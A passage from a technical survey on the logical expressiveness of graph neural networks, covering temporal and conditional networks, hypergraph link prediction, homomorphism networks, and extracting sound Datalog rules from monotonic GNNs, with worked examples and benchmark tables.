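None of the three designs can tell whether x knows the same person in both months. If all nodes have the same colour, every node in both histories has one neighbour each month, and the argument for the paired graph and the ring applies to each snapshot separately. The logic of Sälzer and colleagues cannot express this classifier either, because its "some neighbour" operator refers only to the edges at a single time.

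Gao and Ribeiro (2021), in *On the Equivalence Between Temporal and Static Graph Representations for Observational Predictions*, propose a different order of steps, called *time-then-graph*. A sequence model, such as a recurrent neural network, first turns the history of each node and each edge into a vector. A GNN then processes a single static graph with these vectors. One message thus contains the whole history of the edge between a and b, as in the remedy with whole-set messages. Gao and Ribeiro prove that this design is more expressive than time-and-graph if the sequence model can distinguish all histories and the GNN is ordinary. With a GNN that can distinguish all graphs, the two designs are equally expressive.

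Chen and Wang place their own networks in this order. From weakest to strongest, they are

1. a recursive R²-GNN on the snapshots
2. an R²-GNN on the single graph with a copy of each relation for each time
3. an R²-GNN on that graph after the transformation, which is as expressive as time-then-graph

The first two differ even without parallel edges. Suppose node 1 knows node 2 and node 4 knows node 5 in month 1, and node 2 knows node 3 in month 2. The classifier "x knew someone in month 1 who knows someone in month 2" is true only at node 1. A recursive network cannot separate node 1 from node 4, because they look alike in month 1 and have no edges in month 2. A network on the single graph can, because node 2 can send information about month 2 to node 1 along their month 1 edge.

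The classifier about the same person in both months separates the second network from the third. A recursive R²-GNN has the same power as the third network if the transformation is applied to every snapshot and the new nodes and their aux edges are present in all snapshots. The node ab then stores the history of the pair, and a and b can exchange information even in months when they have no relation.

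### Experiments

Chen and Wang tested four C2 formulas on artificial temporal graphs with 50 to 1,000 nodes, using 7,000 graphs for training and 500 for testing. In the first three formulas, "contact" refers to a single relation p₁.

- Formula 1: x has at least two contacts at time 1 that are red then, and at least one contact at time 2 that is blue then.
- Formula 2: between 10 and 20 nodes that satisfy formula 1 are not contacts of x at time 2.
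- Formula 3: at least two nodes are contacts of x at both times.
- Formula 4: at least two nodes are related to x by three different relations at three successive times, and meet further conditions on their colours and neighbours.

The table gives the percentage of test nodes that networks with sum aggregation labelled correctly.

| Network | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 | Formula 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
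| recursive R-GNN | 100 | 61.0 | 93.7 | 83.5 |
| recursive R²-GNN | 100 | 93.1 | 94.5 | 85.0 |
| recursive R²-GNN with transformation | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.1 |
| R-GNN on the single graph | 100 | 62.3 | 94.7 | 80.2 |
| R²-GNN on the single graph | 100 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| R²-GNN on the single graph with transformation | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 95.5 |

Formulas 3 and 4 require several relations to the same node, and only the networks with the transformation learned formula 3 perfectly. The others still reached 94 to 95%, which is high for a formula they cannot capture. In these graphs, each pair of nodes that Chen and Wang selected has each relation at each time with probability ½, so about half of a node's contacts at time 1 are also its contacts at time 2. A network can therefore often guess the answer from the number of contacts at each time.

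Formula 2 needs a readout but doesn't test two relations to the same node, so R²-GNNs can capture it without the transformation. The gain from about 93 to 99% with the transformation must come from easier training. Networks with max or mean aggregation did much worse. Even with the transformation, none of them scored above 71% on formula 1, which requires counting to two.

Chen and Wang also used four real relational graphs, including AIFB and AM from the previous section, again with sum aggregation.

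| Network | AIFB | MUTAG | DGS | AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GNN | 91.7 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 89.5 |
| R²-GNN | 91.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 89.9 |
| R²-GNN with transformation | 97.2 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| R-GCN | 95.8 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 89.3 |

The transformation improved the R²-GNN on all four graphs, but on AIFB and on MUTAG, which has 68 test nodes, the improvement was only two nodes. Chen and Wang do not report how many pairs of nodes in these graphs have several relations, and they did not merge parallel edges as Bilgi and Atasu did. It is therefore unclear whether the higher scores come from the ability to detect such pairs or from other effects of the transformation, such as the additional nodes.

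The temporal benchmark Brain-10 has 5,000 nodes, 12 snapshots and about 1.8 million edges, and the task is to assign each node to one of ten classes. The recursive R²-GNN reached 94.8% without the transformation and 94.0% with it, a difference of four of the 500 test nodes. Without a readout, the network improved from 85.0 to 90.9% with the transformation. GRU-GCN, a time-then-graph network, also improved, from 91.6 to 95.0%. In theory, the transformation doesn't make time-then-graph more expressive, but Chen and Wang point out that many practical networks are less expressive than the general design.

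## Classifying pairs of nodes and relations among more than two

Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, and a common task is to predict their missing edges. A rule for deciding whether an edge q(u,v) belongs in the graph applies to an ordered pair of nodes, so it is a formula φ(x,y) with two free variables. For example, "x has a parent who has a sibling y" implies that y is an aunt or uncle of x.

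### Why two separate node vectors are not enough

R-GCN and CompGCN compute one vector for each node. A function called a decoder then predicts an edge q(u,v) by computing a score from the vectors of u and v. Using only these two vectors loses information about how the nodes are connected.

For example, suppose that Ann has a parent Bob, whose sibling is Cleo, and that Dan has a parent Eva, whose sibling is Fay. All six people have the same colour. The two families have the same structure, so Cleo and Fay have equal vectors in every layer, with or without a readout. The decoder therefore gets the same input for (Ann, Cleo) and (Ann, Fay), although the rule is true only of the first pair.

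Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning* that the rules this design can learn are combinations of relational GML formulas about x alone and about y alone, such as "x and y are both red". On six artificial datasets whose rules connect x to y through other nodes, R-GCN and CompGCN predicted at most 6.7% of the test edges correctly.

A network can also start every node with its own learned vector, which separates Cleo from Fay. But it then has no vectors for nodes that were not in the training data. Predicting edges between these new nodes is called inductive link prediction.

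### Marking one node of the pair

Huang and colleagues study a design that they call conditional message passing. To predict the edges of type q that start at u, the network first marks u, the source. It then computes a vector for every node v relative to u:

h₀(v|u) = INIT(u, v, q)

hᵢ(v|u) = COMᵢ( hᵢ₋₁(v|u), AGGᵢ( MSGᵢ,ᵣ(hᵢ₋₁(w|u), q) for every relation r and every r-neighbour w of v ) )

The function INIT must give u a vector that no other node gets, for instance 1 at u and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the model is an R-GNN whose messages may also depend on q. The final vector of v describes the pair (u,v), and the decoder needs only this vector.

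For the rule about aunts and uncles, three entries are enough. Each layer computes

( own entry 1, σ(sum of entries 1 over the hasParent-neighbours), σ(sum of entries 2 over the hasSibling-neighbours) )

The edge hasParent(Ann, Bob) makes Ann a hasParent-neighbour of Bob, and sibling edges run in both directions. With Ann as the source, the vectors are

| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
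|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Bob | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Cleo | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Dan, Eva, Fay | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Only Cleo ends with a 1 in the last entry.

The best-known network of this kind is NBFNet, a 2021 design modelled on the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. Its layers combine the messages with a node's initial vector instead of its previous one. Huang and colleagues prove that this choice does not change which pairs the networks can separate, and it made little difference in their experiments.

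Conditional networks need more computation than methods that score edges from separate node vectors. FB15k-237, a standard benchmark, has 14,541 nodes and 237 relations. One pass of R-GCN gives vectors from which the decoder can score all 50 billion possible edges, while one pass of a conditional network scores the 14,541 edges that share a source and a relation. A network that marks both u and v needs a separate pass for each pair, and one that stores vectors for all pairs at once needs 14,541 times as much memory for them as a network that stores one vector per node.

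### A logic with three variables

The matching logic has formulas φ(x,y) about pairs. They are

- Col(x,y), for any colour Col that a pair can have
- not φ(x,y), and φ(x,y) and ψ(x,y)
- ∃≥N z ( φ(x,z) and r(z,y) ), for a relation r and a positive whole number N

The last formula is true if y has at least N r-neighbours z for which φ(x,z) is true. The variable x keeps its value throughout, and each quantifier moves only the other end of the pair. If Same is the colour of the pairs (u,u), the example becomes

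Parent(x,y) := ∃z ( Same(x,z) and hasParent(z,y) )

AuntOrUncle(x,y) := ∃z ( Parent(x,z) and hasSibling(z,y) )

Written out in full, Parent(x,z) is ∃y ( Same(x,y) and hasParent(y,z) ), so three variables suffice for rules of any length.

Huang and colleagues prove that conditional networks without a readout capture an FO formula φ(x,y) if and only if it is equivalent to a formula of this logic. Their proof turns a graph G into a graph G² that has one node for each ordered pair (u,v), coloured like the pair. G² has an r-edge from (u,w) to (u,v) whenever G has an r-edge from w to v. Since no edge changes u, G² consists of a separate copy of G for each source u. The graph of the two families gives six copies with six nodes each.

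A conditional network is an R-GNN on G², because both compute the same vector for (u,v) in every layer. The formulas also correspond. "At least N r-neighbours satisfy φ" at the node (u,v) of G² means the same as ∃≥N z ( φ(x,z) and r(z,y) ) at the pair (u,v) of G. The theorem that R-GNNs match relational GML therefore carries over to pairs.

The published proof is missing a step, because that theorem concerns classifiers on all graphs and not every graph has the form G². For any graph H, one can easily fill this gap by giving each pair (u,v) the colour of v in H, which makes every copy inside H² identical to H. An FO formula for pairs therefore yields an FO formula for the nodes of H.

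This argument needs arbitrary colours for pairs. In practice, exactly one node has a mark and every relation usually has its inverse, and conditional networks can then capture FO formulas outside the three-variable logic. Suppose x is a club, and the classifier is true at (x,x) if the relation "outranks" is a strict linear order on the club's members. Each member can detect from the mark on x that it belongs to this club. It can then count the members it outranks and those that outrank it. Finally, x can add up the results, which amounts to a readout over its members, and apply the test of Funk and Kojelis from the section on readouts. A formula of the three-variable logic for this classifier would translate into a C2 formula that defines strict linear orders, and no such formula exists. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this case.

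### What conditional networks miss about the source

Huang and colleagues also describe the distinguishing power of conditional networks with a WL test for pairs. In each round, the test recolours (u,v) using its old colour and, for each relation r, the colours of (u,w) for the r-neighbours w of v. A stronger, symmetric version also uses the colours of (w,v) for the neighbours w of u. A network that matches this version has to update the vectors of all pairs together.

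The difference shows in a graph with four nodes u, u′, v and x, all of one colour, and a single edge from x to u′. Because v has no edges, a conditional network without a readout cannot separate (u,v) from (u′,v). The symmetric test separates them because only u′ has a neighbour. R-GCN with a decoder also separates them because it gives u and u′ different vectors. Neither design is therefore stronger on every pair. Conditional networks find connections between two nodes, but without a readout they may miss information about the source that does not reach v.

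Adding inverse relations makes both tests strictly stronger, but the symmetric test still separates some pairs that the asymmetric test with inverse relations does not. In the four-node graph, inverse edges give v no new neighbour, so the asymmetric test still fails. Conversely, the section on relation types describes two nodes with different outgoing edges. If each is paired with an isolated node, the asymmetric test with inverse relations separates the two pairs, but the symmetric test without them does not.

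A global readout solves the problem with the source, because it can add up a vector that is zero everywhere except at the marked node and so copy information about u to every node. Huang and colleagues prove that conditional networks with readouts capture every formula of a larger logic, which also allows

∃≥N z ( φ(x,z) and not r(z,y) )

As on plain graphs, the new entry is σ(readout − sum over the r-neighbours + 1 − N). For example, suppose one graph has a single r-edge from u to v, and a second graph also has an isolated node w. The formula "at least two nodes have no r-edge to y" is false at (u,v) in the first graph, where only v lacks such an edge, and true in the second, where both v and w lack one. The entry is σ(2 − 1 + 1 − 2) = 0 in the first and σ(3 − 1 + 1 − 2) = 1 in the second. No formula of the original logic, for networks without a readout, separates the two cases.

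Huang and colleagues do not prove the converse, and they leave open whether these networks capture even larger logics. One obstacle is that if a quantifier excluded the neighbours under several relations, a neighbour joined by parallel edges would be subtracted twice.

A small experiment confirmed that the readout matters. Each test used two graphs that shared a random five-node part containing the source. The first graph also had two separate triangles, and the second had two separate squares. In each graph, one of these shapes had r₁-edges and the other had r₂-edges. The correct targets were the nodes of the r₁-triangle and the r₂-square. Networks without a readout scored 50%, the same as guessing, because they give the same scores to nodes in r₁-triangles and r₁-squares. Networks with a readout scored 100%, because the two graphs differ in size, with 11 and 13 nodes.

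### Results on knowledge graphs in 2023

Huang and colleagues used two standard benchmarks. FB15k-237 contains general facts from the database Freebase, and WN18RR has 40,943 nodes and 11 relations between word meanings. Each network ranks possible answers to a query. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, and Hits@10 is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top ten. The conditional network in the table has no readout.

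| Network | WN18RR, MRR | WN18RR, Hits@10 | FB15k-237, MRR | FB15k-237, Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 0.367 | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.387 |
| CompGCN | 0.433 | 0.519 | 0.334 | 0.514 |
| conditional network | 0.534 | 0.643 | 0.400 | 0.583 |

The gap was larger on Hetionet, a biomedical graph with 47,031 nodes, where the conditional network had an MRR of 0.479 and CompGCN had 0.152.

In the inductive versions of the two benchmarks, the test graph has new nodes, and the network ranks each correct edge against 50 random wrong ones. Each benchmark has four versions, v1 to v4. The same experiments compared networks with and without the mark on the source:

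| Hits@10 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, no mark | 0.615 | 0.715 | 0.811 | 0.654 |
| WN18RR, with mark | 0.932 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.883 |
| FB15k-237, no mark | 0.777 | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.910 |
| FB15k-237, with mark | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.911 |

Without the mark, a network's score for (u,v) does not depend on the source u, yet such a network did almost as well on FB15k-237. This is probably because most of the 50 wrong answers are implausible for the relation whatever the source is, such as a person when the answer should be a country. The inductive FB15k-237 test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned rules connecting two nodes, and WN18RR is much stronger evidence.

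A global readout made little difference on WN18RR but lowered Hits@10 on FB15k-237, from 0.949 to 0.897 in v2 and from 0.954 to 0.864 in v4. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's many relations, since a sum over all nodes contains little information about any one relation. Restricting the sum to nodes that already have an edge of the query type improved results on all four versions of FB15k-237, for example from 0.804 to 0.835 in v1, but did not help on WN18RR.

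### A rule that needs more than one mark

Qiu and colleagues reached a result similar to Huang and colleagues' theorem by a different method. They treat the marked source as a constant, a symbol that names one particular node. For a fixed query, the rules that conditional networks learn are then the formulas of relational GML with one constant for the source. This logic can express chains of relations of any length, with further conditions on the nodes along the chain.

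It does not cover every useful rule. Consider "x has a friend whose employer is based in y and whose spouse was born in y":

U(x,y) := ∃z ( friend(x,z) and ∃a ( employer(z,a) and basedIn(a,y) ) and ∃b ( spouse(z,b) and bornIn(b,y) ) )

A similar rule, T(x,y), requires only that some friend's employer is based in y and some friend's spouse was born in y, and these may be different friends. The logic can express T by joining two chains with "and", but it cannot express U, because a conditional network that has followed both chains to y cannot check whether they went through the same friend.

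Two graphs with nine nodes each prove this. Both contain two countries, y₁ and y₂, and a node x with two friends, z₁ and z₂, who each have one employer and one spouse. In the *matched* graph, the employer and spouse of z₁ both belong to y₁, and those of z₂ to y₂. The *crossed* graph is the same except that the spouse of z₁ was born in y₂ and the spouse of z₂ in y₁. Every country in either graph has one friend's employer and one friend's spouse, so all the countries have equal vectors, even with inverse relations and a readout. But U is true of x paired with either country in the matched graph, and with neither in the crossed graph.

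Adding more constants solves this problem. If z₁ and z₂ start with different unique vectors, the vectors of their employers and spouses can record whether they are linked to z₁ or z₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that it is enough to assign constants to a rule's nodes with more than one outgoing edge. In U, this is only the shared friend. The graph nodes that will match these are not known in advance, so their method labels every node with more than d outgoing edges, with d chosen by experiment.

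On artificial data, NBFNet predicted all test edges correctly for chains and for T, though the test set for T had only 15 edges. On U it scored 54.1%, which rose to 83.8% with the extra labels. It could score 54.1% without them because every pair that satisfies U also satisfies T, so a network that has learned T ranks the correct answer first if no wrong answer satisfies T. On FB15k-237, the labels raised accuracy from 0.320 to 0.332.

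#### The cost of labels and an alternative

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation*, object that labels make rules too specific. A formula with a constant c describes only the cases in which c is the shared friend. Expressing U for all friends requires an "or" over all the labelled nodes, and the resulting formula fails for new nodes. So the labels give one formula for each graph and do not capture U on graphs of every size. Soeteman and colleagues study networks with node identifiers, which avoid this problem if their answers do not depend on which identifier a node has.

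Yu and colleagues' alternative, PN-GNN, uses no labels. It first runs a conditional network. Then, for each pair (u,v), it combines the vectors of the nodes on paths from u to v, grouped by their distances from u and v. The groups are the nodes one step from both, those one step from u and two from v, and those two steps from u and one from v. The second group, which contains the friends, is the useful one for U.

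In the matched graph, one friend is two steps from y₁, and in the crossed graph, two friends are. Yu and colleagues use this difference in their proof. If T is true, their network computes σ(2 − n), where n is the number of friends two steps from y₁. This is 1 when n = 1 and 0 when n = 2.

This separates the two graphs, but it does not capture U. If a second friend also has an employer in y₁, U can remain true while the network's answer becomes false. No other choice of parameters helps either, as the following variation of the example shows. Give each friend two employers and one spouse, and distribute them as follows:

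| | Employers based in y₁ | Spouse born in y₁ | Employers based in y₂ | Spouse born in y₂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | one of z₁, one of z₂ | that of z₁ | one of z₁, one of z₂ | that of z₂ | true for both countries |
| Graph B | both of z₁ | that of z₂ | both of z₂ | that of z₁ | false for both countries |

In both graphs, each country has two employers and one spouse one step away, and two friends of x two steps away. The conditional network gives the same vector to every node of a given type, whether friend, employer, spouse or country. PN-GNN therefore combines the same vectors in both graphs and gives the same answer.

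Yu and colleagues also tested U on data in which the nodes of the test rules had no labels during training. The table shows the percentage of queries whose correct answer ranked first.

| Network | U | U with new nodes |
|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 54.1 | 56.8 |
| NBFNet with labels | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| PN-GNN | 69.9 | 68.9 |

The labels lost most of their benefit on new nodes, while PN-GNN kept its benefit. In the same kind of test for T, PN-GNN scored only 60.0%, about the same as NBFNet, although both can express T. The differences were small on the real benchmarks. NBFNet, the labelled version and PN-GNN reached MRRs of 0.415, 0.421 and 0.423 on FB15k-237. On WN18RR, they reached 0.551, 0.555 and 0.555.

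### Relations among three or more nodes

Some facts relate more than two nodes. For example, "Hawking studied physics at Oxford and received a BA" relates four, and can be written as StudyDegree(Hawking, Oxford, Physics, BA). A *relational hypergraph* is a set of facts in which every relation has a fixed number of places and the order of the nodes matters. A knowledge graph is the special case in which every relation has two places.

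*Link Prediction with Relational Hypergraphs* (Huang, Romero and colleagues, 2024) defines a network in which each fact sends one message to each of its nodes. The message depends on the relation and on the vectors and positions of the other nodes in the fact. Each node aggregates the messages from all its facts. With two-place relations, a node receives messages from facts in which it comes first and from facts in which it comes second, so inverse relations are built in.

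The corresponding logic, hypergraph graded modal logic (HGML), replaces "at least N r-neighbours satisfy φ" with a condition on facts. Its quantifier has the form "x stands in place i of at least N r-facts whose other nodes satisfy Ψ", where Ψ combines HGML formulas with "and", "or" and "not". Each of these formulas concerns a single node. For example,

Person(x) and ∃m ∃s ∃d ( StudyDegree(x,m,s,d) and not ∃≥2 (w,p) Awarded(w,p,m) )

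is true at people who studied at a university m with fewer than two prizes. The quantifier ∃≥2 (w,p) counts pairs, and so counts facts about m.

Huang and colleagues prove that their networks capture every HGML formula. They conjecture the converse, that every FO classifier the networks capture is equivalent to an HGML formula. The proof for graphs relied on Otto's theorem, so a similar proof would need a version of that theorem for hypergraphs. They also show that the networks have the same distinguishing power as a WL test that records, for each fact, its relation and the colours and positions of the other nodes.

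HGML cannot express "x studied a subject at a university that has won a prize in the same subject". The two facts share both the subject and the university, and Ψ can only describe each of these separately. Suppose one student studied physics at Oxford and another studied chemistry at Cambridge, and all universities have one colour and all subjects another. If each university has one prize, the network gives the same output whether Oxford's is for physics and Cambridge's for chemistry or the other way round. This is the same problem as with parallel edges, with facts in place of edges.

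#### Marking all the known nodes

A query about a missing fact leaves one place open, as in StudyDegree(?, Oxford, Physics, BA). Computing each node's vector independently of the query has the same weakness here as on knowledge graphs. If v and w get the same vector, r(u,v,t) and r(u,w,t) get the same score, even if v is close to u and w is not. The conditional version of the network therefore marks each known node in the query, using a different mark for each place, and then computes a vector for every candidate for the open place.

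In the logic, the marks become constants, so formulas may include conditions such as s = Physics. Huang and colleagues prove that the conditional networks capture every formula of this extended logic, again without the converse. If Physics is in the query, the rule about prizes becomes expressible for that subject:

∃m ∃s ∃d ( StudyDegree(x,m,s,d) and s = Physics and ∃w ∃p ( Awarded(w,p,m) and w = Physics ) )

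The condition on m now concerns a single node, because both facts refer to Physics by name.

HCNet, a simple network of this kind, reached MRRs of 0.414, 0.435 and 0.368 on three inductive benchmarks. The best earlier networks reached 0.200, 0.219 and 0.268, although they used node features that HCNet ignored. When all known nodes got the same mark regardless of their position, HCNet's MRR fell to 0.387 on the first benchmark and 0.392 on the second.

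### Aggregating over patterns

U, the rule about prizes, triangles and parallel edges all pose the same difficulty, because a node has to check several connections that share more than one node. A network can do this in one step if it aggregates over whole patterns instead of single edges or facts. Ten Cate and colleagues study such networks, called deep homomorphism networks, over relational databases.

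A pattern is a small graph, or a small set of facts, with one node chosen as its root. A homomorphism maps the nodes of the pattern to nodes of the input so that every edge or fact of the pattern maps to an edge or fact of the input. It may send different nodes of the pattern to the same input node. For each homomorphism that sends the root to x, the layer multiplies numbers computed from the vectors of the other nodes, then adds up the products.

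If the pattern is a single edge, this is ordinary message passing. If it is a triangle and all the numbers are 1, each triangle containing x counts twice, because its other two corners can be assigned in two ways. In a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-cycle, the result is 2 at the triangle's nodes and 0 at the four-cycle's nodes, so one layer captures "x lies on a triangle". A pattern with one neighbour and two edges of different types captures Both, the formula for two relations to the same node.

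For U, the pattern has a source, a friend, an employer, a spouse and a country, which is the root. The source contributes its mark to the product, and the other nodes contribute 1. The sum at y₁ is 1 in the matched graph but 0 in the crossed graph, because no friend there has both an employer and a spouse that belong to y₁. This rule needs no labels for the friends and also applies to new nodes.

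A network can also require different nodes of a pattern, also called a template, to map to different nodes of the input. A template with two neighbours of x then matches only if x has at least two neighbours. This lets even a network that takes a maximum over the matches count to two, which the max networks from the section on aggregation cannot do.

The drawback is that one must choose the patterns in advance, and a pattern with m nodes can have up to nᵐ⁻¹ matches at each node of a graph with n nodes. No finite list of patterns captures all of FO. If every pattern has fewer than k nodes, the network cannot distinguish a cycle of 2k nodes from two separate cycles of k nodes, since each connected part of a pattern covers only a stretch of a cycle. But the FO formula "x lies on a cycle of length k" is true only at nodes of the second graph.

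## Reading and checking the rules of trained relational networks

A trained network is a list of numbers, and nobody has written down the rule it follows. The link with logic can help in two ways. For some networks, an algorithm can turn the numbers into a list of rules that gives the same answers. For others, an algorithm can decide whether some graph would make the network give a forbidden answer.

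### Datalog rules and soundness

Datalog is a rule language for databases. A Datalog rule has a body, which is a list of conditions joined by "and", and a head, which is one new fact. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, give the example

Author(x,y) and Author(x,z) and Likes(y) → Recommend(z)

If the user likes a book y, the rule recommends every book z by the same author. A program is a finite set of rules, which here apply only once, so no rule can use another rule's conclusions. Rule bodies contain no negation, though some versions allow inequalities such as y ≠ z.

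A rule is sound for a network if, on every dataset, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. The network may also predict other facts. A sound program that derives every fact the network predicts is equivalent to the network.

Adding facts to a dataset never removes a conclusion that a rule has derived, because a rule body that was true stays true. It can remove a conclusion of a network with negative weights, because a new neighbour may lower the final value.

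### Networks without negative weights

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, therefore study R-GNNs with simple layers that meet four conditions:

- No weight is negative, although the constants in the vector b may be.
- The aggregation is max-k-sum, which adds the k largest values. This includes the maximum (k = 1) and, with no limit on k, the ordinary sum.
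- The activation function never decreases, is never negative and has no upper limit. ReLU qualifies, but sigmoid and truncated ReLU do not.
- The final step answers "true" if an entry reaches a threshold t.

New facts can then only raise the entries, so a true answer stays true. But a sum can involve any number of neighbours, while a rule has a fixed number of variables. The proof closes this gap by showing that only a limited number of neighbours matters. For the last layer, this number is

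C = (β − b) / (w × ε), rounded up

where β is the smallest whole number that the activation function maps to t or more, b is the smallest constant, w is the smallest non-zero weight, and ε is the smallest non-zero entry that a node can have one layer earlier. C neighbours that contribute anything are enough to reach the threshold, so max-C-sum can replace the sum without changing any answer. The same formula, with (β − b)/w as the new threshold, gives the limit for the layer before.

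Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every such network is equivalent to a program of tree-like rules. The variables of a tree-like rule form a tree with the head variable at the root, and the rule may require the children of a node under one relation to be different from one another. These rules are another way of writing GML without "not", the logic matched to monotonic networks in the section on aggregation.

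### A worked extraction

Consider a one-layer network for papers with the colours Award, Survey and Landmark and the relation "cites". It computes only one entry, for Landmark:

ReLU( 2 × own Award entry + number of surveys that cite x − 1 )

The threshold is 2. With β = 2, b = −1, w = 1 and ε = 1, the limit C is 3, so a fourth citing survey never changes the result.

Checking a rule involves replacing its variables with nodes in every way that the inequalities allow. Each replacement gives a graph that contains only the facts in the body. The rule is sound if the network predicts the head on every such graph.

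| Body of a rule for Landmark(x) | Lowest value at x | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| x has an award | 2 − 1 = 1 | no |
| x has an award and a survey y cites x | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | yes |
| two different surveys cite x | 2 − 1 = 1 | no |
| three different surveys cite x | 3 − 1 = 2 | yes |
| surveys y, z and w cite x, without inequalities | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |

The last rule fails because y, z and w may all be the same survey. Every other sound rule only adds conditions to one of the two sound rules in the table, so the program is

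Award(x) and cites(y,x) and Survey(y) → Landmark(x)

cites(y,x) and Survey(y) and cites(z,x) and Survey(z) and cites(w,x) and Survey(w) and y ≠ z and y ≠ w and z ≠ w → Landmark(x)

If the network takes the maximum instead of the sum, three citing surveys give 1 − 1 = 0, so only the first rule remains. In general, the rules of max networks need no inequalities. Tena Cucala and colleagues also prove the converse, that every program of tree-like rules without inequalities is equivalent to a monotonic max network.

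The general procedure lists all tree-like rules up to a certain size and keeps the sound ones. The root may have at most as many children as the product of the number of layers, the number of relations, the largest vector length and C. This limit is 9 in the example, but 528 for a network with two layers, four relations, vectors of 22 entries and C = 3. Tena Cucala and colleagues therefore present the extraction as possible in principle and leave a practical procedure to later work.

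### Rules that predict edges

To predict edges, the earlier work on max networks adds a node for each ordered pair (a,b) whose members occur together in a fact. The colours of this node stand for the relations from a to b. Four new edge types connect the pair to a, the pair to b, the pair to its reverse (b,a), and a to b. The network can therefore predict an edge only between nodes that already share one, so it cannot learn the rule "R(x,y) and R(y,z) → R(x,z)".

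Tena Cucala and colleagues tested this method on twelve inductive benchmarks from three knowledge graphs (FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995) and compared it with AnyBURL and DRUM, two systems that learn rules directly. The monotonic network had the highest accuracy of the three systems on four benchmarks. At least 96% of the facts it predicted were correct, but it found only 28 to 80% of the missing facts, partly because many of them connect nodes that share no other fact.

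They then extracted all non-redundant sound rules with one or two conditions in the body, from 22 rules on the smallest WN18RR benchmark to 90,467 on the largest FB15k-237 benchmark. These short rules reproduced almost all the predictions. Many were sensible, such as the rule that being a sibling is mutual.

### What the restriction costs

These comparisons do not show how much the restriction itself reduces performance, since neither competing method is a GNN. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of the same two-layer R-GCN with sum aggregation, one with unrestricted weights and one with every negative weight set to 0 after each training step. (This is Matthew Morris, not the Morris whose WL results appear in the first section.)

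Some of the datasets come from LogInfer, a tool that adds the consequences of a set of rules to a knowledge graph, so the correct rules are known. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of the added negation-free rules that are sound for the network without negative weights.

| Dataset | Rules added | Any weights | No negative weights | Added rules that are sound |
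|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | R(x,y) → S(x,y) | 98.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| WN-sym | R(x,y) → R(y,x) | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| FB-hier | R(x,y) → S(x,y) | 92.2 | 97.5 | 54 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | R(x,y) → S(x,y); R(x,y) and not S(y,z) → T(x,y) | 89.0 | 66.9 | 52 |
| FB237v1 | none | 68.4 | 75.0 | |
| NELLv1 | none | 60.4 | 91.9 | |
| WN18RRv1 | none | 94.0 | 95.2 | |

The restriction lowers performance by 22 points where the data follow rules with "not", which a monotonic network cannot express, and barely lowers it elsewhere. The large gain on NELLv1 calls for caution because the researchers choose the threshold t on a validation set. In the validation sets of the last three benchmarks, most pairs share no fact in the input, so the network cannot predict them and few examples remain for choosing t.

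### Why ordinary R-GCNs have no sound rules

Morris and colleagues found no sound Datalog rule for any R-GCN they trained with unrestricted weights. This was true even on a dataset where most correct answers follow from rules of the form R(x,y) → S(x,y) and the network reached 99.7% accuracy.

A small change to the Landmark network shows how this can happen. Suppose that each citing paper with an award now also contributes −0.01. If three surveys without awards cite x, the value is 2 and the answer is true. Adding one citing paper that has an award but isn't a survey lowers the value to 1.99 and makes the answer false, although the body of the rule is still true. A longer body doesn't help, because whatever value v it guarantees, adding more than 100 × (v − 2) such papers brings the value below 2.

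In a deeper network, the harmful nodes can be several steps away from x. Morris and colleagues call an output entry *unbounded* if, for some colours and some chain of relations, the nodes at the far end of the chain make a negative contribution to x that grows with their number, and no rule for such an entry is sound. They tried 1,000 random combinations of colours and relations on each trained network and found that every output entry was unbounded.

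Soundness is a strict standard, since a single graph, however unusual, is enough to make a rule unsound. The altered Landmark network still follows both extracted rules on any graph where no paper with an award cites another paper. The R-GCNs may therefore still have learned something about the rules behind the data, but none of those rules is guaranteed to hold on every graph, and high accuracy does not reveal this.

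Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise, which sets the smallest weights to 0 until more than a chosen share of the output entries is monotonic. On WN-hier_nmhier, the results were

| Required share of monotonic entries | Accuracy | Added negation-free rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| no requirement (ordinary R-GCN) | 89.0 | 0 |
| more than 0% | 79.5 | 0 |
| more than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
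| more than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| no negative weights at all | 66.9 | 52 |

With the weakest requirement, accuracy falls by 9.5 points and still none of the added rules is sound.

### Mean aggregation

With mean aggregation, non-negative weights are not enough to make a network monotonic, because a new neighbour can lower the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) proves that very few rules can be sound for such networks. It considers rules whose bodies use colours, "and", "or" and "at least N neighbours satisfy φ". If such a rule is sound, simpler sound rules cover all its cases. These mention only the colours of x and whether x has any neighbour under a given relation.

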